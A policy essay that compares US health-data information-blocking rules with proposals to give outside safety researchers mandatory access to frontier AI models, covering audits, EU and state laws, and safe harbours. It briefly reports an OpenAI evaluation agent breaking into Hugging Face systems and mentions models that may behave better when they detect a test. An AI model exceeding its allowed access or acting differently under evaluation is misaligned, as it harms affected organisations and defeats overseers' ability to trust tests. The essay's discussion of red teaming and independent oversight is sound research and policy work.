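# Mandatory researcher access to frontier AI models and the lessons of US health data rules

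## Health records held by vendors, AI models held by developers

Information blocking is the US legal term for obstructing the flow of patient data. Since April 2021, federal rules have prohibited it by companies that make certified health record software, networks that carry records between organisations, and health care providers such as hospitals and doctors. Any of them may still withhold data if an exception applies, such as the ones for requests that are infeasible to meet and for practices that protect security.

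A law on artificial intelligence could likewise require the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to let outside researchers examine those models for dangers. It could excuse refusals on grounds similar to those in the health law. Congress passed that law in 2016, so there is now a decade of practice to learn from.

### Why vendors and hospitals held data back

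An electronic health record system is the software in which a hospital or doctor's practice keeps diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. In 2008, fewer than one in ten US hospitals reported using fully electronic systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* reports that by 2024, more than 99 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals and 91 percent of office-based physicians had adopted certified software.

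The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes the rules on sharing health data and certifies record software. Some government documents from 2024 to 2026 call it ASTP or ASTP/ONC. According to HHS, an executive order created the post of National Coordinator in 2004, and Congress wrote it into law in 2009. Certification is voluntary, but ONC notes that other federal, state and private programmes encourage or require certified software, so vendors that want to sell to hospitals have good reason to seek it.

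Public money paid for much of the move to electronic records. The HITECH Act of 2009 set up payments for hospitals and clinicians who adopted certified records and put them to real use, and by the end of 2014 these payments totaled more than $28 billion. Congress had expected records to move with patients from one provider to another, but often they did not. In December 2014 it asked ONC how many vendors and providers were blocking data and what to do about it. ONC reported back in April 2015.

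Most of the complaints in ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) concerned software vendors, and many were about what they charged. Some vendors allegedly charged a fee every time a user sent, received or looked up a patient's record. Others charged high prices for an ordinary connection to a local laboratory, or for extracting a customer's own data when the customer wanted to switch products. ONC accepted that vendors' costs differ, but did not think that costs explained all of the variation in price. Some vendors also refused to connect to particular competitors, or would do so only on terms that amounted to a refusal. Some of them cited security, and some gave no reason.

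Hospitals find it expensive to change vendors when it is expensive to export their records. And if records move easily only between customers of the same vendor, each new customer gives nearby hospitals a reason to buy from that vendor too. This second effect still seems to influence purchases. KLAS Research, a firm that tracks the market for health software, found that hospital leaders who chose the vendor Epic in 2025 gave easy data exchange with regional partners as one of their reasons. Epic's software now runs in 43.7 percent of US acute care hospitals, which hold 56.9 percent of the beds, while Oracle Health has 21.9 percent of hospitals and Meditech 14.7 percent. Fierce Healthcare also reported, in *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, that 35 percent of a sample of Oracle Health's customers told KLAS either that they might leave or that they wanted to leave and could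 not.

Hospitals also had a motive to restrict exchange, since patients whose records transfer easily can more easily go elsewhere. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* cites an estimate that health systems lose millions of dollars a year this way. It adds that a group of doctors may want exchange to be easy for arriving patients and difficult for departing ones. ONC gave the example of a secure messaging tool that could reach a large national network of providers. The vendor and the hospital could configure it so that doctors had to pick recipients from a drop-down list containing only the hospital's own affiliates.

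When hospitals explained a refusal, they most often cited privacy and security law, and in many cases the law did require them to withhold the records. But people also told ONC of providers who cited the federal health privacy rule, known as HIPAA, to refuse records that another provider needed for treatment, a disclosure HIPAA expressly permits. Some of these refusals may have been pretexts and others may have come from staff who had misread the rule, but the refusal letter looks the same in both cases.

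ONC told Congress that it could not confirm individual cases of blocking or reliably estimate how common it was, though it had little doubt that blocking was happening. It had about 60 unsolicited complaints from 2014, plus testimony, press reports and conversations with people in the industry. It had heard mainly from the accusers, and it lacked the contracts, prices and technical documents it needed to judge a case.

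Surveys filled part of the gap. Between October 2015 and January 2016, the researcher Julia Adler-Milstein surveyed leaders of health information exchanges, the organisations that pass records between providers. Half of the 60 who answered said that vendors routinely blocked data, and another third said they did so occasionally (Healthcare Innovation, *Information Blocking is Routine and Fairly Widespread, Survey of HIEs Finds*). In a 2019 survey described in ONC's *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges* (2021), 55 percent of exchanges said that vendors blocked data at least sometimes, and 30 percent said the same of health systems. The most common complaint about vendors was high prices, which 82 percent of exchanges had seen limit the flow of data sometimes or often. The most common complaint about health systems was refusal to share data, reported by 56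 percent.

These percentages reflect the perceptions of organisations whose whole business is moving data, at a time when no rules defined which refusals were unlawful. They are best read as a measure of how often exchanges felt obstructed. The link between blocking and competition is more persuasive. Exchanges reported more blocking in regions where record vendors competed harder, and earlier research that ONC cited in 2015 had found that hospitals in more competitive markets were less likely to share data with outsiders. If poor technology were the whole explanation, there would be little reason to expect refusals to rise with competition.

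### The Cures Act and its slow start

ONC told Congress in 2015 that existing federal law did not cover much of this conduct. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in late 2016. The Act defined information blocking, roughly, as a practice likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information (EHI), unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it. The prohibition applies to three groups, called actors: developers of certified health IT, health information networks or exchanges, and health care providers.

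ONC explained in *Information Blocking* (2022) that EHI is the same digital information that patients already have a right to see under HIPAA. The rules apply to the data rather than the product, so a developer that sells one certified program must also share the EHI in its uncertified programs.

Congress split the work of running the regime among agencies. ONC writes the definitions and exceptions, and can withdraw certification from a developer that blocks information. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigates complaints and can fine developers and networks up to $1 million per violation. OIG cannot fine hospitals or doctors for blocking information as providers, so it refers them to another agency, which can reduce their payments from federal health programmes.

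None of this was in place when the Act passed, and building it took most of eight years. ONC published its rule, with eight exceptions, on 1 May 2020. It first set a compliance date of 2 November 2020, then moved it to 5 April 2021. For the first 18 months the duty covered only a standard list of data elements, and on 6 October 2022 it widened to all EHI. ONC said the delays were meant to give actors ample time to revise their practices.

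The rule on fines for developers and networks took effect on 1 September 2023, almost seven years after the Act (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023). Penalties for providers followed on 31 July 2024. Under the provider rule, which ONC and CMS summarised in *21st Century Cures Act* (2024), a hospital that blocks data loses three quarters of that year's increase in its payment rates from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which CMS runs. The rule does not penalise conduct from before its effective date, so a hospital that unlawfully refused to send records in 2022 faces no penalty under it, even though the ban on blocking data was already in force. The ban also covers many laboratories, pharmacies and nursing homes, but the 2024 penalties apply only to providers in particular Medicare programmes.

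In September 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General and ONC promised to step up enforcement in their *Enforcement Alert* (2025). Healthcare Dive reported that in March 2026 the National Coordinator told lawmakers the government still had not levied a penalty.

### Why outside researchers need the developer's consent

A foundation model is an AI model that can handle a range of general tasks, such as producing text, images and audio, and other companies often build their own products on it. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep the model closed by storing the weights on servers they control, and outsiders send it questions through a chat app or an API, which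 lets one program call another.

An outside safety researcher is a person or group that looks for dangers and flaws in a model and neither works for its developer nor belongs to a government. One team might try to make a model disclose private information, while another tests how readily it produces convincing fake news photographs. Much of the work is red teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its own model. They can also catch problems that staff overlook through knowing the design too well (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*).

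Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen, of the consultancy AWO, interviewed researchers and mapped the access offered by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They found that the developers controlled every step. Developers chose which researchers to admit to their programmes, and could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also set the prices, which could be high for a large set of tests, though some developers offered subsidised access.

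A developer could also withdraw access it had already given. Red teaming often means asking a model for what the terms of service forbid, and a developer that enforces those terms may suspend the researcher's account. Few of the six developers had an adequate way to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit or a closed account, but Harrington and Vermeulen judged that the existing promises might be too weak to remove the fear. Most of the developers also did not disclose enough about which version of a model was running or which filters were applied to it, so a second team could not be sure of repeating the first team's experiment.

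Harrington and Vermeulen picked the six partly because each already ran some scheme for researcher access or for reporting harms, so if anything the sample makes the industry of the time look better than it was. The findings describe 2024, and the details of particular programmes are now out of date, but researchers' dependence on developers does not rest on those details. A hospital in dispute with its software vendor at least has its own patients, paper records and contract, whereas someone who wants to study a closed model has nothing to study until the developer grants access.

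How much researchers can then learn depends on the depth of their access. With black-box access, they see only a model's inputs and outputs, however often they query it. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internals. White-box access reveals all of them, including the weights, which lets researchers examine the whole model but could also let them use it to launch a competing product.

In 2024 researchers could use developers' APIs to collect large numbers of answers and, with many models, to do some fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. They often could not access the base model, the version before the developer trains it to behave as a product, or the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Harrington and Vermeulen found that deeper access to models, internal data and documentation, which some research may require, was unavailable. Developers withheld training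 data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed structured access, in which outsiders study a model through controlled channels and never receive a copy of the weights. They asked developers to build such programmes, and policymakers to create one with an independent body as intermediary, so that the developer would no longer decide alone who gets access. By then the EU, the UK and the US had all endorsed some form of outside testing, but none had compelled developers to open their models to independent researchers.

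Suppose a legislature required developers to give researchers access to their models but, like the health data rules, let them refuse requests that were infeasible or would endanger security. Based on how those rules have worked since 2016, what would be likely to happen?

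## Audits, government testing and independent research under current AI rules

By December 2026, the EU and several US states had passed laws on the safety of frontier models, and six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House. Some of these rules let outsiders examine a model or the developer's records about it. But the outsiders are nearly always auditors or government agencies, whose work differs from independent research.

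In an audit, the developer pays an outside firm to check whether the developer meets a standard, such as a law or its own safety policy. In government testing, an agency examines the model, often for dangers to national security. In independent research, outside safety researchers study whatever they think matters. People call all three "external access", but a different party is in charge of each.

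| | Who picks the question | Who sees the result | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whoever wrote the standard | The auditor and the developer, then often a regulator | Usually the developer, which can remove sensitive parts |
| Government testing | The agency | The agency, and usually the developer | The agency, if it chooses to |
| Independent research | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher, within the developer's terms |

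If someone suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test, a researcher with access could start investigating the same day. An auditor would investigate only if the audit standard covered the question, and a government agency would first have to decide that it was worth the time.

The rules also differ in how much they require of developers. A developer with a duty to grant access must let somebody in, but one with a duty to disclose only has to report whether outsiders took part in testing a model, and it can comply by reporting that none did.

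### The EU's Code and the Commission's own tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Act lets developers do this in-house, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Code of Practice, which explains how a company can comply with the Act, sets a firmer requirement, but signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta as one that declined.

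Signatories to the Code "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own tests. They also promise these evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". This duty to grant access covers the model itself as well as documents about it. Adequate access may include the numbers the model computes internally, the scores it gives to possible next words, its written reasoning, and a version with minimal safety guardrails if one exists. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release.

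How much access evaluators get depends largely on how "adequate" is interpreted. The Code lists what access "may" include, and deeper access has to be compatible with the model's security. A company that allowed evaluators only ordinary queries could argue that this was adequate for the risk in question, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was.

The Code also exempts a signatory from the outside evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, or if the signatory cannot find qualified experts. The developer makes the first assessment of whether either exemption applies. A company that upgrades its model in small steps could try to claim the first exemption each time. The second somewhat resembles the infeasibility exception in the health data rules, because a developer that offers too little time or money may well find nobody qualified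 to do the work.

Even this version was contentious. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The Commission can also test models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to do so, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An academic could be one of these experts, but would be working on the Commission's questions.

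Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines warning that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to run evaluations, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

On 1 June 2026, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to a restricted group in April, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The Commission negotiated this access before it could enforce the Act, which it was due to begin doing in August.

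### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information but not to grant access to their models. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then took it out of the final text. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also required outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed before signing after fierce opposition. CSIS reports that, on outside evaluation, both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used it.

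Under SB 53, California can still fine a large developer that promises outside testing and fails to arrange it, though the developer chooses whether to make that promise. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and engage with third parties. Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in this framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

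The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further and contains both duties. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that covers "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". From 1 January 2028, it must also hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year, and the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

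The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, which limits what is "reasonably necessary". An auditor could probably insist on seeing test records and internal policies, since the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. It would have a weaker case for running new experiments on the model, unless a proper audit required them.

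To keep audits independent, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may limit copying and note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted. If any unredacted audit reports or working papers reach the state, Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law. An outside researcher would therefore learn what the auditor concluded, but might not get enough detail to check it.

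Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor whose client withholds documents can record the problem in its report or take it to the attorney general.

It is not entirely clear which companies these state laws cover. The Illinois audit applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and California uses similar thresholds. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold, made by xAI and OpenAI, but Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too. CSIS's count is probably too low because developers often do not publish how much computing power they used.

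The frontier model section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, forbids developers to punish employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The fine is at most $1,000 per violation. The law firm Davis Polk notes in *Connecticut's AI legislation* that these rules impose no public disclosure duties on developers. The rules also do not provide for outside access, and they protect only employees, not outside researchers, from retaliation.

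Under the Illinois law, lending a model to a third party mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore share an unreleased model with researchers without first publishing the report that a release requires.

More states may follow Illinois. In August 2026, the disclose.io project, which presses organisations to publish policies for people who report security flaws, reviewed ten state bills and laws in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. A New York bill would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, with state accreditation from 2029. A Massachusetts proposal would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Both provisions are meant to check that developers comply, and disclose.io found that neither gives anyone access to a model.

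### Federal testing and the export controls of June 2026

The federal government tests AI models before release under agreements with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the government, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) attributes the government's growing interest in testing largely to the AI model Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help.

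On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which developers can submit their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release, so that it can assess national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

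In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, which was still unpublished (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not see the rules under which the government was testing models. A government might have good reasons to keep its findings about a dangerous capability secret, but the need to hide its testing procedure is less clear.

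On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. The government's action forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

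For almost three weeks, researchers could not count on using either model, regardless of what Anthropic wanted. Even a directive limited to non-citizens would affect many people working on AI safety, including research groups abroad and foreign staff at American universities.

An access law would have to specify what happens when a researcher has a right to use a model and the government forbids it. Under the Cures Act, withholding health records is not information blocking when another law requires it. A similar clause would protect an AI developer that obeyed an export order. It would also let the government suspend the researcher's right at short notice, so legislators might want to specify how long a suspension can last and who can challenge it.

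### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

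The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced several. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no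 deadline for finishing.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check, perhaps just because contracts take time to sign. A company could therefore meet the December deadline without having shown the auditor anything, so we can infer little from it about what an auditor will be able to see.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require annual outside audits of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The wording is close to that of the Illinois law, but auditors would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

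The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. It would judge both whether the developer's precautions are good enough and whether the developer follows them. The developer would have to give it "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment.

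The bill also includes measures to prevent developers from using confidentiality to obstruct verifiers. Security rules for verifiers must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access. The verifier sends that report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If officials think the developer has removed too much from the public version, they can ask the Commerce Department to review it. A developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of delay counts as a separate violation.

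Of the US measures, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the health data rules. It would require developers to respond to requests, limit the grounds for restriction, and fine them for refusing. But the Cures Act lets a hospital request records from a competing hospital's software vendor, whereas under the FRONTIER Act only an organisation the developer has hired could make requests. The developer could choose among licensed verifiers, and a verifier that wants its contract renewed has some reason not to ask for too much. The bill seems designed with this problem in mind, since it requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

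A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialised group, so an independent research team might gain access that way. The team would have to accept the verifier's confidentiality rules and work on the verifier's assessment, so it would be acting as an auditor during that work.

The bill had no hearing scheduled by 24 August, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. If a later Congress passed the same text, the law could displace the Illinois audit before anyone had learned much from it.

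### Whether an independent researcher can demand access

None of these measures gives an independent researcher a right to demand access to a frontier model, though the EU comes closest. Apart from the evaluations that developers commission before release, signatories to the Code promise to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for their testing. This could help researchers whom the developer has not hired. But only companies that chose to sign have made these commitments, and a researcher whom a signatory turns away can complain to the Commission but has no individual right to enforce. A separate EU law lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

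Researchers have no comparable promise in US law. The disclose.io review found that none of the ten state measures has a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act does not have one either. Some federal policies offer partial protection. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to decline cases under the main federal hacking law when the conduct was good-faith security research, but by its own terms the policy gives nobody an enforceable right. It also does not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

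The new state laws could make some research harder. Several require developers to plan for the risk that a model will carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. A criminal's request to find a weakness in a network looks much the same as one from a tester hired by the network's owner, so a cautious developer may block both. The laws concern disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which ordinary security research never approaches. But developers filter requests by the capability involved, before anyone could know how much damage a request might do.

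disclose.io acknowledges that this effect of the laws is a prediction, and developers were blocking such requests before the laws existed. In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, the models' safety guardrails blocked them, and they had to use an open-weight model on their own machines. An unaffiliated researcher with a similar request is unlikely to do better than the victim of a break-in.

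Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that developers offer a safe harbour to external safety researchers and support those they have vetted. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers decide whom to vet. disclose.io wants developers to publish their criteria, so that researchers without a university or company affiliation can qualify.

It also proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. Developers could still refuse requests related to such research, but they would find it harder to blame the law, as some health care providers did when they cited HIPAA to withhold records it allowed them to share.

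## What counts as blocking access

A law on researcher access has to define the conduct it forbids. The simplest version would require developers to answer each request within a set time. Congress went further for health data by banning interference in general and leaving ONC to decide which kinds are reasonable.

### The elements of information blocking

ONC's *Information Blocking 101 Review* (2026) divides the legal definition into six elements, and conduct is information blocking only if all six are present. The conduct must come from an actor, involve EHI, and be likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of that EHI. The actor must have the required state of mind. No law may require the conduct, and no exception may cover it.

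A software company is an actor only if it has at least one certified product at the time. Certification is voluntary, so a company could escape the ban by giving up its certificates, though it would lose customers who need certified software. The US has no such certification for frontier models, so an access law would need another test, such as the computing power and revenue thresholds in the state laws. It would also have to deal with companies that resell models, since many customers reach frontier models through another company's cloud service. ONC holds each actor responsible for its own conduct. If an access law covered only developers, a cloud company could close a researcher's account without violating the law.

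The conduct can be an act or an omission. To interfere means "to prevent, materially discourage, or otherwise inhibit", and a practice need only be likely to have that effect, so an investigator does not have to show that a patient was actually denied a record. Using EHI includes writing to a record as well as reading it, so a vendor may be interfering if it lets an outside program read records but not add to them. A similar question would arise for a developer that let researchers query a model but not fine-tune it.

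The "required by law" element covers only interference that a statute, regulation, court order or binding settlement requires. A hospital that withholds a record under a privacy law that permits but does not require this needs an exception.

### Two standards of knowledge

A developer or network breaks the rules if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access. A provider breaks them only if it knows that the practice is both likely to interfere and unreasonable. Both standards are set by statute in the U.S. Code, so ONC cannot change them by regulation. The rules define neither "knows" nor "unreasonable", according to the Sequoia Project, a non-profit that works on health data exchange, but HHS has suggested that "knows" means actual knowledge.

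A hospital clerk might refuse to send a file to another hospital because they wrongly believe that HIPAA forbids it. If the hospital does not know that the refusal is unreasonable, it has not blocked information. A vendor that made a similar mistake when designing an export tool would have a weaker defence, because a company in that business should know what its tool will do.

The statute gives no reason for the difference, but it may reflect the different work that vendors and doctors do. A vendor designs the software, writes the contracts and sets the prices, so it can foresee how they will affect the flow of data. Doctors mostly use software that somebody else designed, and they have to weigh each request against privacy law and the patient's welfare. If the law punished them for honest mistakes, some would release records they should protect.

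On this reasoning, a frontier developer belongs with the vendors, because it trains the model, writes the terms and runs the servers. Some of its decisions look more like the clerk's, such as when a security team has to decide quickly whether an account belongs to a researcher or a criminal. A "should know" standard would hold the developer responsible for some honest errors. That seems tolerable if the developer usually has to restore the account after a first error and nothing more.

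### Interference before anyone asks

Several of ONC's examples of likely interference do not involve refusing a request. In one, a hospital buys a patient portal that can send records to another doctor but leaves that feature switched off. In another, a vendor does not publish the web address that apps need to connect to its system. If the hospital and the vendor only had a duty to answer requests, neither would have violated it, because patients do not ask for a feature they cannot see, and an app maker cannot send a request without the address.

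In other examples, the actor does receive a request and doesn't refuse it, but grants it late or on bad terms. A provider that could supply a record the same day takes several days. A contract requires the maker of a patient app to hand over all its intellectual property. A vendor charges exorbitant fees to an outside program that helps doctors make decisions, because the vendor sells a competing program.

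The ban can also cover new technology. In December 2025, ONC advised that obstructing automated tools, including AI agents, could count as interference, because the definition of interference does not depend on how someone tries to get the data. ONC's *Where are we and where do we go from here?* (2026) collects this and other recent guidance.

The drawback of a general ban is vagueness. ONC judges practices case by case, so an actor may not know in advance whether a particular contract term counts as interference. ONC once proposed to list interfering practices in the regulations, including delays and discriminatory contract terms, but it withdrew the proposal on 29 December 2025. A duty to answer requests is much easier to enforce, because a regulator can check when a request was made and whether it was answered. An access law could include both, with a deadline for replies and a general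 ban covering developers who discourage people from asking.

### The ten exceptions

ONC creates an exception when it considers an activity reasonable and necessary, and thinks that actors might otherwise avoid it out of uncertainty about the law. The original eight exceptions had become nine by April 2024, when ONC (2024) published a fact sheet on them, and ONC's *HTI-3 Final Rule* added a tenth. The first six below excuse an actor that does not fulfil a request, and the other four concern how it fulfils one:

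- Preventing harm: interfering with access to protect a patient or another person from harm.
- Privacy: refusing a request to protect someone's privacy.
- Security: interfering with access to protect the security of EHI.
- Infeasibility: refusing a request that the actor cannot feasibly meet.
- Health IT performance: interfering with access to maintain or improve a system.
- Protecting care access: withholding data that could expose people to legal action over reproductive health care.
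- Manner: limiting the way in which the actor supplies the data.
- Fees: charging for access.
- Licensing: setting licence terms for technology that others need in order to exchange data.
- TEFCA manner: supplying data only through TEFCA, a national framework for exchanging records.

The exceptions are voluntary. An actor that meets the conditions of one can be certain that its conduct will not count as information blocking, though other laws may still require it to release the data. ONC notes, for example, that a hospital bound by HIPAA must let patients see their own records even if an exception applies. ONC also says that an actor that doesn't meet the conditions has not necessarily blocked information. Someone must still show that the other elements of information blocking are present.

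All ten exceptions were still in force in late 2026, although the legal basis for one looks weak. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the HIPAA rule on reproductive health care, and the American College of Physicians says the care access exception depends on that rule. The exception nonetheless remains in HHS's *45 CFR Part 171*, the federal regulations on information blocking.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to shorten the list of exceptions by deleting the TEFCA exception, and to tighten the manner and infeasibility exceptions. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, ONC thought actors could misuse parts of the infeasibility exception against competitors. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 cut 14 of the 60 certification requirements but delayed the decisions on information blocking.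 The rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), amends the regulations on certification and TEFCA but leaves Part 171 unchanged. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, had objected to the proposed changes and welcomed the delay. Vendors therefore keep all three exceptions for now, including the parts of the infeasibility exception that ONC thought were open to misuse.

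### A parallel definition for AI developers

A statute could ban any practice that a frontier developer knows, or should know, is likely to prevent, materially discourage or otherwise inhibit good-faith safety research on its model, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. Under such a statute, much of what developers do now would at least need an exception.

Terms of service are an obvious example. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbade users to bypass rate limits or safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy in 2025 forbade jailbreaking (prompting a model in a way that defeats its safeguards) without its prior approval. In its policy of the time, Google also forbade circumventing safety filters, but said it might make exceptions for scientific reasons. Red teaming usually involves at least one of these activities.

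Such terms would probably count as interference even if the developer never enforced them, since they discourage researchers who read them. Under a "should know" standard, they could still count as interference even if the developer meant to stop criminals, because any developer can foresee that red teamers will break the same rule. The developer's purpose would matter if it claimed an exception.

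Suspending a researcher's account is a clearer case. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney produced near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he posted his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen was studying copyright rather than safety, but a safety researcher whose results embarrassed the company would have been just as vulnerable to a ban.

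App registration is a close counterpart in health data. An app cannot connect to a vendor's system until the vendor registers it, and ONC calls it "highly suspect" for a vendor to refuse to register an app that patients use to get their records. A vendor of certified software must register an app within five business days of verifying who made it. An access law could set a similar deadline for deciding appeals against suspensions. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that developers offer researchers fast-track appeals, though voluntarily.

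Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send in a given period, are harder to classify. A study that needs a million answers would take 100 days on an account limited to ten thousand a day. By analogy with the provider that takes days to fill a request it could fill the same day, the cap would be interference if the developer had computing power to spare. If the developer needed the cap to keep the service usable for other customers, something like the performance exception should apply. Outsiders cannot see how much spare capacity a developer has, so the law would have to require the developer to disclose it.

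A ban on interference can stop a developer from overcharging researchers, but it would not make research affordable. ONC objects to fees unrelated to a vendor's costs, and it does not let actors base fees on what the requester might earn from the data. A developer that charges researchers the same API price as everyone else would be hard to fault on either ground, yet a large test may still cost more than a university group can pay. Making such research affordable would take a subsidy from the developer or from public funds.

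Nondisclosure terms don't fit the definition well, because a researcher who signs them still gets access. They harm the people who never learn the result. US health law treats this as a separate problem. ONC lists seven conditions that developers must meet to keep their certification, and the "Communications" condition bars them from restricting what customers say about matters such as a product's usability or security. An access law could copy this condition.

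A developer comes closer to interference when it demands control over publication in return for access. A university team that has to publish its work could not accept a veto, so it would not get access to the model. A short delay is easier to defend. Security researchers often hold back a finding while a company fixes the flaw, and a law could allow a set period for this without letting the developer suppress the paper.

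### Safe harbours since 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers who follow their policies on disclosing flaws. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and not to suspend their accounts, which it calls a technical safe harbour. Researchers need both, because a developer that had only promised not to sue could still block their work by suspending their accounts.

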